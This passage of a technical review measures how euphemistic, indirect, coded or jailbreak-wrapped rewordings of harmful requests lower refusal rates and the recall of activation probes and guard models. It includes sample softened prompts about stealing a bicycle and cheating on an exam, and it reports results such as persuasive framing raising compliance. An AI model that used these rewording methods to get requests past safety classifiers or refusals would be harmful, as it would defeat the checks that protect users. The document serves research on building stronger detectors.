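A useful experiment would phrase the same harmful requests for specific details in both the present and past tense, and report recall at a fixed threshold for a probe and a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same prompts. It would also need harmless past-tense questions on the same topics, such as how the police caught bicycle thieves in the 1990s. Without these questions, even the probes in *The Entanglement Wall*, which flagged most harmless requests on harmful topics, would probably score well.

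## Euphemism and indirect wording

A past-tense question can still name the harmful act, as in "How did thieves steal bicycles?" A euphemism replaces the name with something milder. "How do I help myself to my neighbour's bicycle?" is less explicit than "How do I steal my neighbour's bicycle?", but it has the same aim and needs the same answer.

An asker can also leave the aim implied: "My neighbour's bicycle stands locked in the yard all night. How might it leave with me before anyone wakes up?" No word in this question stands in for "steal", so the reader has to work out the aim from the situation. (Terms with a second meaning that only insiders know are a different case, because most readers can't work out the aim at all.)

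A euphemism removes one cue that a detector could use, but hinting at the aim instead of stating it can remove nearly all of them. In the made-up exam classifier, "How do I get a little help in my chemistry exam without getting caught?" scores 0.4, just above the threshold, because it still contains "caught". The indirect exam question contains neither "cheat" nor "caught" and scores −1.6.

### Swapping one word

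The best measurements of single-word swaps concern refusals, not probe scores. *Which Words a Model Fears* took harmful prompts that eight open models refused and tried to replace the word that named the harm with a synonym without harmful associations. It produced valid rewrites for 64% of the prompts. For about a quarter, no such synonym would have kept the meaning ("bomb" is one example), and the remaining rewrites failed structural checks.

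Where a suitable synonym existed, replacing a harm-related word with a milder one lowered the refusal rate by 0.08 to 0.23, depending on the model. It also lowered the activations just before the reply by 0.61 to 0.88 standard deviations along a direction derived from harm-related words. Replacing a neutral word lowered them by at most 0.08. A probe at this position would probably give the softened prompts lower scores too, though the researchers didn't test one.

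It is less certain that the requests kept their meaning, because only language models checked the synonyms. The measured harmfulness of the responses also rose by at most 0.04, much less than refusals fell, so many of the extra answers were apparently harmless. Either the models answered safely, or some of the synonyms made the request milder.

### Three versions of 647 requests

Karne reworded whole requests and measured the effect on a language model and on seven detectors. The 647 harmful requests came from three public datasets, and each has an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. An invented set about the bicycle might be:

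- indirect: "My neighbour's bicycle stands locked in the yard all night. How might it leave with me before anyone wakes up?"
- direct: "How can I take my neighbour's bicycle without my neighbour finding out?"
- blunt: "Tell me how to steal my neighbour's bicycle and get away with it."

Each original request was used unchanged at the level it fitted, and a language model wrote versions for the other two levels. Only 14 originals were already indirect, so the model wrote nearly all the indirect prompts, and they may share patterns of phrasing that real users' requests don't have.

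Two judge models compared each new version with the original. They were to accept the new version only if a compliant answer to either one would also satisfy the other. They also scored explicitness from 1 to 10, and each version had to score at least two points above the next milder one. The average scores, from mildest to most explicit, were 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1. More than a third of the sets needed more than one attempt.

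Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67. The rewriting model refused 29 of these, mostly on biological topics, so the final set has fewer of the most sensitive requests. Karne dropped another 24 because the direct and blunt versions were only paraphrases of each other.

Two human annotators checked 100 sets. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83 sets, but ranked all three versions in the intended order in only 38 and 33, mostly because they rated the direct version more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two levels is therefore reliable, but small differences between direct and blunt wording mean little.

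The levels differ in more than euphemism. An indirect version could use a hypothetical, a story or an innocent pretext, and a blunt version could add that the act was illegal or that the asker wanted to get away with it. The levels also differ in length, with a median of 46 tokens for indirect prompts, 20 for direct ones and 32 for blunt ones. Length alone can't explain the results, because every detector flagged the blunt prompts most often, and their median length falls between the other two.

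### How often the detectors flagged each version

The protected model, Gemma-4-31B, received every prompt eight times. It answered 12 of the 647 requests at least once when they were worded bluntly, 71 when they were worded directly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 27, 114 and 482 respectively.

Three of the seven detectors used Gemma's activations, and the other four were guard models. Of the first three, the linear probe reads the last token of the request, the attention probe weighs every token of the input, and the third is a version of Latent Guard. Karne trained the two probes on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful, from the safety dataset WildGuardMix. All seven detectors' thresholds were set to give a 1% false-alarm rate on prompts from real chats.

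| Detector | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The table gives the share of requests that each detector flagged. Because the same 647 requests appear at every level, differences in topic between requests can't explain the drop. The two probes missed more than half of the indirect requests, and their access to activations gave them no clear advantage. They did much better than Llama Guard 3, slightly better than Qwen3Guard, and worse than WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. (The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are noisy. Its threshold is so close to the maximum score that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs, so Karne took a majority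 vote over three.)

A linear probe that averaged over all the tokens of the request did worst among the activation-based detectors, flagging 21% of indirect requests and 96% of blunt ones. Averaging had helped when requests contained a few typos, which leave most tokens intact. An indirect request may have no alarming words, and its early tokens come before the aim is clear, so the average probably includes many low scores.

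Karne did not run a word-count or sentence-embedding classifier on these prompts. The guard models use only text, but they are large language models trained on other data, so their results don't show whether the probes lost less recall than a TF-IDF classifier with the same training would have. Such a classifier would probably do badly, because the rewriting model was instructed to avoid explicit harm vocabulary in the indirect versions. Mishra and colleagues compared probes with both word-count and sentence-embedding classifiers, but on other reworded prompts.

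### Recall on the requests that the model answers

Flagging a request adds little protection if the model would have refused it anyway. Karne therefore calculated recall separately for the 307 indirect requests that Gemma always refused and the 340 that it answered at least once.

| Detector | AUROC, indirect requests | Recall, refused | Recall, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
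| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |

The two probes had the highest recall on refused requests but did worse than three of the four guard models on answered ones. Their AUROC, which was above 0.9, doesn't reflect this difference.

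It makes sense that a probe would miss the requests its own model answers, because both the refusal and the probe can fail if Gemma's activations contain little sign of harm. A guard model computes its own activations, so its mistakes don't have to coincide with Gemma's, although many did.

However, the refused and answered groups contain different requests. Gemma may have answered the milder ones, in which case lower scores for those would be partly correct. Karne sorted the requests into eight categories of harm and found that the guard models, taken together, flagged refused requests more often than answered ones in every category. This makes severity a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because severity also varies within categories such as fraud, and the breakdown didn't include the probes.

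Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in softer wording. Counting how many of the softer versions each detector missed avoids the comparison between groups. The linear probe missed 270 and the attention probe 259. The guard models missed between 153 (gpt-oss-safeguard) and 321 (Llama Guard 3).

Allowing a false-alarm rate of 10% reduced the number of misses, but the linear probe still missed 107 of the 344 requests and the attention probe missed 93. The choice of harmless prompts for calibration matters just as much. When Karne set the 1% threshold on a different collection of chats, the linear probe missed 326 requests and the attention probe missed 328. A recall figure for indirect requests therefore means little without a description of the harmless prompts used to set the threshold.

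Combining a probe with a guard model did not solve the problem either. Together, the attention probe and gpt-oss-safeguard, each at its own 1% threshold, missed 116 of the 344 and flagged 1.7% of harmless prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard alone also missed 116 when its threshold was loosened to about the same false-alarm rate.

### The fall in the model's harm reading

To find out why the activation-based detectors failed, Karne took the direction from the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones, at the last token of the request. A prompt's "harm reading" is how far it lies along this direction, measured in standard deviations among harmless prompts, and 1% of harmless prompts have a reading above 2.1.

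| Average harm reading | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests Gemma refused | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Requests Gemma answered | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each group contains different requests at each level, so the change within a single request is more informative. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 between the blunt version and the one it answered. A drop of that size would take a request from 5 to 1.2, well below the threshold. Latent Guard flags prompts by this same reading, so it misses the softened versions. A trained probe's score falls in the same way to the extent that its weights point in a similar direction.

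The reading could fall for two reasons. Karne concludes that the model represents the softened request as less harmful, which is consistent with the model then answering it. But the direction comes from the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. If the harmful prompts were blunter, the direction partly measures bluntness, and the reading would fall even if the model still represented the request as equally harmful. Both explanations may be true, and a drop along one direction can't distinguish between them.

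Zhao and colleagues concluded, more hopefully, that a model's understanding of harmfulness is more robust than its decision to refuse. In their experiments, the harm reading often stayed high for jailbreak prompts that the model answered. The results probably differ in part because some of their jailbreaks added a suffix or a template around a harmful request and kept its words, whereas softening removes them. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and the refusal direction before the reply begins, which is closer to what happened with the softened requests.

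The results for the detectors themselves conflict less than they seem to, since Latent Guard was well ahead of Llama Guard 3 both times. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that had worked against a Qwen2 model, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. Of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, Latent Guard caught 24% and Llama Guard 3 caught 4%. These figures may be lower partly because of the strict 1% limit on false alarms, which the original Latent Guard doesn't have.

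### Making a request look blunter to a guard model

If a detector treats bluntness as a sign of harm, making an indirect request's activations look blunter should change the detector's verdict without any change to the text. Karne tested this on Qwen3Guard. In this guard model, too, the harm reading fell by an average of 2.1 when the same 344 requests were worded more softly.

For half of the requests, Karne calculated how the guard's activations moved from the indirect to the blunt version and averaged these shifts. Let $\hat e$ be the average shift scaled to length one, and $s$ the average length of the individual shifts. For indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered, the experiment replaced each activation vector $h$ in eight of the guard's layers with

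$$h + \alpha\, s\, \hat e,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

In another version, Karne removed the part of $\hat e$ that lay along the guard's harm direction $\hat u$, leaving $\hat e - (\hat e \cdot \hat u)\,\hat u$, and scaled the result to length one. For a third version, Karne computed the direction from 450 harmless chat prompts, also rewritten at three levels. The table shows the share of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged.

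| Strength $\alpha$ | Explicitness | Harm direction removed | Learned from harmless text | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The rows for $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ are the most relevant, because a push with $\alpha = 1$ goes farther along $\hat e$ than rewording typically does. Individual shifts point in somewhat different directions, so their average length is greater than the distance they typically cover along $\hat e$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the harm reading rose by 2.4, about as much as softer wording had lowered it.

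With the harm direction removed, the push kept roughly half of its effect at these strengths, while the harm reading moved by at most 0.2. Bluntness therefore affects the guard's verdict through something other than this one direction. Karne points out that the guard may also represent harm along other directions, which the removal would not have affected.

The direction learned from harmless text contains no difference between harmful and harmless requests, yet at full strength it raised the harm reading by 3.8, compared with 3.3 for the direction learned from harmful requests. In Qwen3Guard, at least, the harm reading therefore partly measures bluntness. However, the instructions used to rewrite both harmful and harmless prompts ask for charged vocabulary at the blunt level, so some harmless requests may contain alarming words.

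All of this concerns one guard model. Karne didn't steer the model under protection or test whether a probe on it would change its verdict, so for activation probes the explanation rests on the falling harm reading. The push also went only to harmful requests. If it made Qwen3Guard flag harmless requests just as readily, that would be further evidence that the guard was responding to bluntness as such. (The dependence on wording isn't fixed, since fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on such rewrites reduced it considerably.)

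### Is an indirect request a milder one?

A euphemistic request may be asking for something less harmful, in which case the detector should score it lower. The best evidence against this objection comes from the grading, mentioned earlier, of Gemma's replies against the original requests. Both automatic graders rated at least one reply harmful for 297 of the 344 newly answered requests (86%).

Human annotators were even less likely to call the answers mild. They saw the original request next to a reply to a reworded version and decided whether the reply gave the asker something usable. They weren't told that the wording might have changed. One annotator said yes for all 198 replies they rated, the other for 194 of 200. These results also show that Gemma understood what the softened prompts asked for, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the misses.

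Some of the remaining 47 requests may really have become milder. The 86% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply out of as many as eight, not the share of replies that were harmful. It doesn't extend to single-word swaps, where measured harmfulness rose much less than refusals fell.

The evidence that the aim stayed the same is weaker. The human annotators saw all three versions side by side, and the judge models saw each new version next to the original. Anyone who has just read "Tell me how to steal my neighbour's bicycle" can tell what the person asking about the yard wants. A detector is given only the indirect version, which people with innocent reasons might also type. A detector that estimates how likely the asker is to mean harm should give it a somewhat lower score, even if the answer would be equally dangerous. That could justify part of the drop in the flag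 rate, but measuring how much would require asking annotators who have seen only the indirect version what they think the person wants.

Some of the original labels may be wrong too. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) reviewed a small guard model's mistakes by hand. The model had missed harmful requests with no explicit harm word and flagged harmless remarks because of words like "punish" and "charge". They also found benchmark labels that were hard to defend, such as "unsafe" for "How can I wipe out the competition and emerge victorious?" Many of the doubtful cases were in Aegis 2.0, which includes short remarks taken from longer conversations and labelled based on the whole conversation.

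Aegis 2.0 supplied 193 of the 647 requests that Karne used. Gemma answered 57% of the indirect requests from Aegis 2.0 and 54% and 49% of those from the other two datasets, so Aegis 2.0 isn't responsible for the main result. But Gemma also answered 12 bluntly worded requests, and 8 of them came from Aegis 2.0, as one would expect if a few of that dataset's prompts were never harmful.

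## Dog whistles and coded language

Most readers can work out what a euphemism means, but only some can understand coded language. Suppose pupils at one school start calling a cheat sheet a "bookmark". If one of those pupils types "How do I make a bookmark small enough for my pencil case?", they are asking for help with cheating, though the same question from almost anyone else would be about paper craft.

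This "bookmark" is a new code, and nobody outside the school could guess its meaning from the sentence. Slang is different, even if it began as a code. "Crib" also has an innocent meaning, but dictionaries list its use for a cheat sheet, and a detector can learn that use from ordinary text. A dog whistle is an ordinary phrase with a second message for some hearers, which the speaker can deny having meant. Most Americans hear "wonder-working power" in a political speech as just rhetoric, but people who know the phrase from a hymn may recognise the speaker as an Evangelical Christian.

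A code can turn into slang as it spreads, and Wan, Li and Huang (2026) point out in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* that a code conceals its meaning less well as it becomes popular. They found 184 coded expressions in Chinese-language reviews of American businesses. Of these, 111 occurred only once, while the most common occurred 102 times.

### How well language models interpret codes

Some reviewers use codes to warn other Chinese speakers without the owner noticing. "Spicy chicken" (*là jī*), for example, sounds almost like the word for "trash" (*lājī*). Wan and colleagues collected 7,744 reviews, 900 of which contained a code. They gave five language models a definition and some examples of coded language, then asked them which reviews contained it.

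The models also had to predict each review's star rating. The researchers then replaced every code with its intended meaning and repeated the test. In the table, precision is the share of flagged reviews that contained a code, and the rating error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Rating error, coded | Rating error, decoded |
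|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67% | 92% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 43% | 1.90 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 68% | 1.30 | 0.89 |

Decoding made almost no difference for Gemini and DeepSeek, but it removed about a third of the error for the two small models. That matters for probes, because researchers usually probe small open models, and Llama 3.1 8B is a favourite. (The newest models in the table date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better.)

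The rating test is lenient, though. The most common code only replaces a grammatical particle for a playful tone, so missing it doesn't lower a model's score. The rest of a review also often reveals the writer's opinion.

Codes from closed groups are harder for models to interpret. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to define terms from two extremist forums, and experts graded the definitions. For one forum, 44.7% were correct when the prompt contained only the term and a definition of in-group language. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term, 90.3% were correct. Most of the gain came from the posts, so the model often inferred meanings from usage rather than recalling them.

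For the other forum, ten posts brought the figure to only 73.5%. de Kock and colleagues suspect this is because its members prefer acronyms and symbols, whose meaning is harder to infer from context. A safeguard would have less context than the model had here, since a user's request seldom includes ten examples of how a group uses a word. The researchers also note that developers commonly remove toxic text from training data. This makes models less likely to produce such text, but it may also remove the posts a model could have learned the codes from.

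### Deniability

It is unclear what a paraphrase must preserve when a sentence has a second meaning that its speaker can deny. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether that second meaning is part of what the sentence means.

The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready proposed in 2018 that a speaker who uses a dog whistle conveys both a message and a persona (the kind of person the speaker is). *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) builds on this account, using examples such as "cosmopolitan", which many people understand as "worldly" and a few as "Jewish". Hearers who recognise the speaker's persona can combine it with the words to work out the second meaning. Everyone else hears only the literal meaning, and a speaker who is criticised can claim to have meant only that. Some dog whistles, like "wonder-working power", signal the persona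 without changing the message.

The philosopher Justin Khoo argued in 2017 that coded phrases such as "inner city" have no second meaning. A hearer who already believes that most people in the inner city are Black will take a remark about the inner city to be about Black people, and a speaker can count on that inference without stating it. A speaker who denies having mentioned race is then literally correct. But if the phrase has only its literal meaning, a synonym should work equally well. That is plausible for "inner city", but "miraculous strength" would not identify a speaker as an Evangelical the way "wonder-working power" can.

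The philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguished overt dog whistles, which the intended audience consciously recognises, from covert ones, which influence hearers who don't notice them. A covert dog whistle tends to stop working once people point it out. A standard example of the covert kind is a 1988 American campaign advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder who had committed rape while on leave from prison. Critics soon called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced Horton's name through speeches in Congress and found that the speakers who used it in 1988 were very conservative, but those who used it soon afterwards were more liberal.

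On each of these accounts, the message depends on the words and also on who is speaking, what the hearers already believe, or an effect the hearers couldn't report. A test can't replace a plain term with a dog whistle and assume the label still holds, because an insider may read the two versions as the same request while everyone else reads them as different ones. The label has to specify a speaker and an audience. Even insiders may be poor annotators of covert dog whistles, which work on them without their noticing.

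### The 2023 glossary

Most computational work on dog whistles in English starts from a glossary that Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled from academic papers, news articles and community wikis. It lists 340 dog whistles, mostly American, with over 1,000 variant forms. Each entry gives the term's second meaning, the persona it signals and at least one real example.

They used it to test GPT-3, already an old model when the paper appeared. First they asked it what each phrase meant, using 12 versions of the prompt. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning at least once for 80.3% of the dog whistles, but it gave that meaning in only 8.5% of answers when the prompt neither defined "dog whistle" nor hinted that the meaning was secret, compared with 54.3% when the prompt did both.

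Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles. Over many attempts, it produced 153 of the 340, or 45%. It found 69.4% of those from politics and other formal settings, but only 12.9% of those that originated online. Journalists and academics have written a great deal about political dog whistles, which may explain some of this gap. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised articles that expose particular phrases.

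In a third experiment, they inserted ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles into 237 hateful sentence templates. They scored the resulting 7,665 sentences with Perspective API, a widely used Google service for detecting toxic text. Sentences with dog whistles had lower average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity than sentences with ordinary group names or slurs.

This is a clear weakness in a moderation tool, but not necessarily an error by the standard of Perspective API, which estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. A reader who takes "cosmopolitan" to mean "worldly" will see only hostility towards well-travelled people. The templates are also openly hateful, whereas real dog whistles often appear in much milder sentences, which would probably score even lower.

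### The same phrase in different contexts

Most phrases in a glossary of dog whistles also have innocent uses. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the coded uses from the innocent ones. They searched Reddit comments and records of the US Congress for the glossary's phrases and found about 7 million matches. They then used GPT-4 to classify a random sample of over 100,000 matches three times each, and kept only those classified as coded every time.

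This left 16,550 examples, about one in six of the sample. The true share of coded uses may be higher, because the method favours precision over recall. Precision was 95.7% in a trial on 124 hand-labelled examples and 85.3% when the researchers checked 400 examples from the finished dataset. A further 4% of those 400 were coded uses with a meaning the glossary doesn't list. For instance, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a coded attack on Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals.

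Most of the remaining errors involved people who referred to a coded meaning without endorsing it. In one example, a member of Congress warned that Muslims feared the campaign against terrorists would become a war on Islam. Kruk and colleagues note that scholars also disagree about intent. Saul accepts that people can use a dog whistle unintentionally, while others treat intent as essential. A dataset's labels therefore depend on which definition its builder chooses.

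Kruk and colleagues also gave 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle, to four language models and 62 crowdworkers. With a few examples in its prompt, the best model, a version of Gemini, was right 86.7% of the time about whether a dog whistle was present, 75.5% about which phrase it was and 73.5% about what it meant. The crowdworkers scored 66.8%, 49.0% and 47.3%. These low scores make ordinary crowdworkers a poor source of labels, but they aren't surprising, since dog whistles are supposed to escape most people's notice.

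An invented example shows the effect of adding a coded phrase to a keyword list. Suppose 400 of 10,000 restaurant reviews are insulting, and a detector catches 300 of them and wrongly flags 96 of the other 9,600. Its recall is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. The phrase "spicy chicken" means "trash" in 20 of the insulting reviews the detector missed and refers to the dish in 200 harmless reviews.

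If the detector flags every review that contains the phrase, it catches the 20 insults and recall rises to 80%, but it also wrongly flags 200 harmless reviews, ten for each extra insult caught. False alarms rise from 96 to 296, a rate of 3.1%. A list entry can't catch the insults without also flagging the harmless reviews, because the phrase is the same in "The spicy chicken was worth the wait" and "The service was spicy chicken".

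The surrounding words distinguish these two sentences, and a text-only classifier can use them too if its training data contain the code. In other cases the text isn't enough. "Nothing but spicy chicken here" could be a complaint about the menu or the whole restaurant, and a detector would need the star rating or the reviewer's other posts to tell which.

Keyword lists also become outdated. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave several methods a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and scored how well they found the rest, combining precision and recall but giving precision more weight. Word-vector models, which look for terms that occur in similar contexts to the known ones, scored at most 1.9% on posts from Gab, 2.5% on Twitter and 5.9% on a Reddit collection in which every post contained a dog whistle.

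Their own method, EarShot, scored 2 to 20 points higher than earlier methods, depending on the collection. It uses sentence embeddings to find posts similar to those with known dog whistles, and then either has a language model pick out the suspicious phrases or filters the posts and extracts keywords. Some versions of the filter keep only posts that a toxicity or hate-speech classifier flags, which is questionable given how low dog whistles scored on Perspective API.

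These scores probably understate what the methods can do, because only phrases already in the reference list count as correct. Finding a real dog whistle that isn't on the list would lower a method's precision.

### What a probe could add

An activation probe receives the same text as a TF-IDF classifier. Its possible advantage is what the language model learned about the phrase during training. If the model has seen many posts in which pupils call a cheat sheet a "bookmark", its activations for the pencil-case question may reflect that meaning. If the code is newer than the training data, or a filter removed the posts, the activations will represent the ordinary meaning, a strip of card. Training the probe on labelled examples of the code wouldn't give the model the missing knowledge. The probe could learn to respond to the word "bookmark", but then it would be no better than a keyword list.

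The model's activations also have to represent the coded meaning while it processes the request. GPT-3's answers show that a model can have learned a code and still leave it out of its output unless the prompt hints at a secret meaning, and a probe normally works without such a hint. The activations may still represent the second meaning when the output omits it. David and Fomin added an instruction to classify the message before they read the probe, which might bring out the second meaning, but they didn't test it on codes.

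The read position matters too. In "Spicy chicken is the only way to describe the service", a probe applied at "chicken" can't take "service" into account, because that word comes later. A max probe keeps the highest score of any token, so if the phrase alone raises the score in an innocent use, harmless words later in the sentence can't lower it.

For many coded requests, a probe's miss is less serious if the model can't decode the request. If it can't decode the pupils' request, it will explain how to cut and fold a strip of card, and the pupil will learn nothing about cheating. The miss is dangerous when the model can decode the request well enough to help. Requests for text that other people will read are an exception, because a slogan containing a requested dog whistle still works as one even if the model interprets the phrase literally.

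The study closest to a direct test is on implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred without openly hateful words. In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression on the internal activations of three chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They also asked the models whether each post was implicit hate speech or neutral. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The "flag everything" column is calculated from the share of hateful posts in each dataset.

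| Dataset | Flag everything | Asking the model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCN (Chinese) | 0.67 | 0.26–0.66 | 0.74–0.77 |
| Latent Hatred (English) | 0.52 | 0.10–0.39 | 0.58–0.63 |
| ISHate (English) | 0.12 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.55–0.66 |

The probes did much better than the models' own answers, but the comparison favours the probes. Each probe was trained on 80% of the dataset it was tested on, while the models got no examples. The models' answers were also so poor that flagging every post would have done about as well or better. More importantly, the probes were not compared with a text-only classifier that had the same training.

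Wei and colleagues also put general explanations of coding strategies, such as puns, abbreviations and irony, in front of each post before reading the activations. One version of this raised a Llama 2 model's score on Latent Hatred from 0.63 to as much as 0.70, but lowered another model's score on ISHate from 0.55 to between 0.14 and 0.41. The explanations didn't decode the particular terms in a post, so a model that didn't know a code would still have had to guess it.

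*AERIC* (2026) tests a probe on implicit harm in a model's replies, such as polite advice that gradually becomes dangerous. The probe was trained mainly on openly harmful text and uses the model's activations as it generates the reply. With Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.71 on one set of dialogues and 0.86 on a set of harmful advice. The best guard model on each set reached 0.69 and 0.82, with uncertainty intervals that overlap the probe's. Training on explicit harm therefore transfers to implicit harm to some extent, but detecting harm that emerges over a reply is a different problem from detecting a phrase with a hidden meaning.

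None of these experiments measures how much recall a harmfulness probe loses when a dog whistle or a new code replaces the usual term in a request. They also don't compare that loss with a text-only classifier's, or test whether a probe does better on codes its model can define than on codes it can't. The last test would be the most informative. A probe that flags coded requests only when its model can define the code, and doesn't flag the same phrases in innocent contexts, would be using knowledge that the text alone doesn't provide.

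## Activation probes and text classifiers on the same reworded prompts

In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues published the most direct comparison of probes and text-only classifiers, training both on the same examples and testing both on the same reworded prompts. Every detector they trained was close to perfect on familiar prompts. On 2,248 reworded prompts, a linear probe did better than a TF-IDF classifier but no better than a classifier that used sentence embeddings.

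The activations came from 15 chat models by four developers, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For each model, Mishra and colleagues built 38 activation-based detectors, 19 for the last token of the request and the same 19 for the last token before the reply. The detectors included linear probes, MLP probes and versions of Latent Guard, with training sets of 100 to 2,000 examples per class.

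### The reworded prompts

Each test prompt is an existing request in a new wording that makes it look more like a prompt of the opposite class.

| Group | Prompts | Label | What the rewording did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rewording | 662 | harmful | used question form, slang, technical terms, dialect or misspellings |
| Persuasive framing | 750 | harmful | added an argument that the request was legitimate |
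| Disguised harmful | 300 | harmful | wrapped the request in a jailbreak |
| Disguised harmless | 300 | harmless | wrapped a harmless request in the same way |
| Alarming harmless | 236 | harmless | made one or two words sound violent or criminal |

The first two groups come from SORRY-Bench. To build it, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, phrased them all as commands and reworded each one in 20 ways. Mishra and colleagues left out the translations and ciphers. Turning the commands into questions changed the compliance rates of eight models of 2024 by between −13 and +2 percentage points. Persuasive arguments had a much larger effect. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the original requests and with 82% to 95% of the persuasive versions, depending on the type of argument.

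The two disguised groups come from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of 262,000 prompts with replies. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how jailbreak tactics were collected from real conversations with chatbots and combined into new prompts. The dataset also includes harmless prompts that have the form of a jailbreak. These make it a stricter test than SORRY-Bench, because a detector can't do well by treating the jailbreak form as a sign of harm.

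One Claude model created new harmless prompts that sound alarming by changing a word or two in ordinary Alpaca instructions. For example, "How do I do well in my chemistry exam?" might become "How do I kill it in my chemistry exam?" A second Claude model then checked that the request was the same and still harmless. The only human check covered ten pairs, about two of which were weak.

Every prompt keeps the label of the request it came from, and some of these labels are debatable. For example, the *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) lists legal advice as a category that users may disregard if they consider such requests acceptable. If the test includes such prompts, they probably lower every detector's figures.

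Persuasive framing might also change the request itself. Xie and colleagues noticed that replies to persuasive versions sometimes contained a list that looked like help but didn't provide what the original request asked for. Mishra and colleagues had a language model grade 45 replies to persuasive prompts that a simple refusal check had counted as answers, and it judged only 4 to give harmful help. But the figure was also 4 out of 45 for surface rewordings, which barely change a request, so the low number more likely reflects cautious replies than altered requests.

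### Results with the same training examples

The table compares detectors trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. The probes and Latent Guard use the last token of the request. For the recall column, Mishra and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged as many harmless reworded prompts as the model refused. The median model refused 4.5% of these prompts, or about 24.

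| Detector | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, reworded | Recall, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | at least 0.998 | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | at least 0.998 | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| MLP probe | at least 0.998 | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 0.96–0.98 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Embeddings, logistic regression | 0.98–0.99 | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Embeddings, MLP | 0.98–0.99 | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (trained elsewhere) | 1.000 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
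| The model's own refusals | – | – | 32.1% |

The linear and MLP probes and the two embedding classifiers all lost between 0.17 and 0.20 in AUROC. The TF-IDF classifier lost slightly more, 0.21 to 0.23, and Latent Guard lost about 0.35. Access to the model's activations therefore did not make the probes noticeably more robust than a classifier built on a small embedding model.

The linear probe's AUROC was 0.060 higher than the TF-IDF classifier's, and the probe was clearly better in 14 of the 15 models. Its AUROC was only 0.015 higher than that of logistic regression on embeddings, and the probe was clearly better in three models and clearly worse in one. The MLP probe and the embedding MLP performed equally well. The probes evidently detected more than individual words, but a separate model could extract equally useful information from the text.

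With less training data (500 examples per class), logistic regression on embeddings had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the best activation-based detector. The linear probe's recall was higher with 500 examples per class (36.6%) than with 2,000 (31.5%), but small differences in recall mean little because about two dozen harmless prompts determine each threshold.

Latent Guard did worse than the probe partly because it averages over all layers and partly because it doesn't learn weights. Mishra and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Projecting activations from a single layer onto the direction between the harmful and harmless averages raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74, and learning the weights raised it to 0.81. With this much training data, the learned direction no longer matched the one between the averages (the cosine between them was 0.32).

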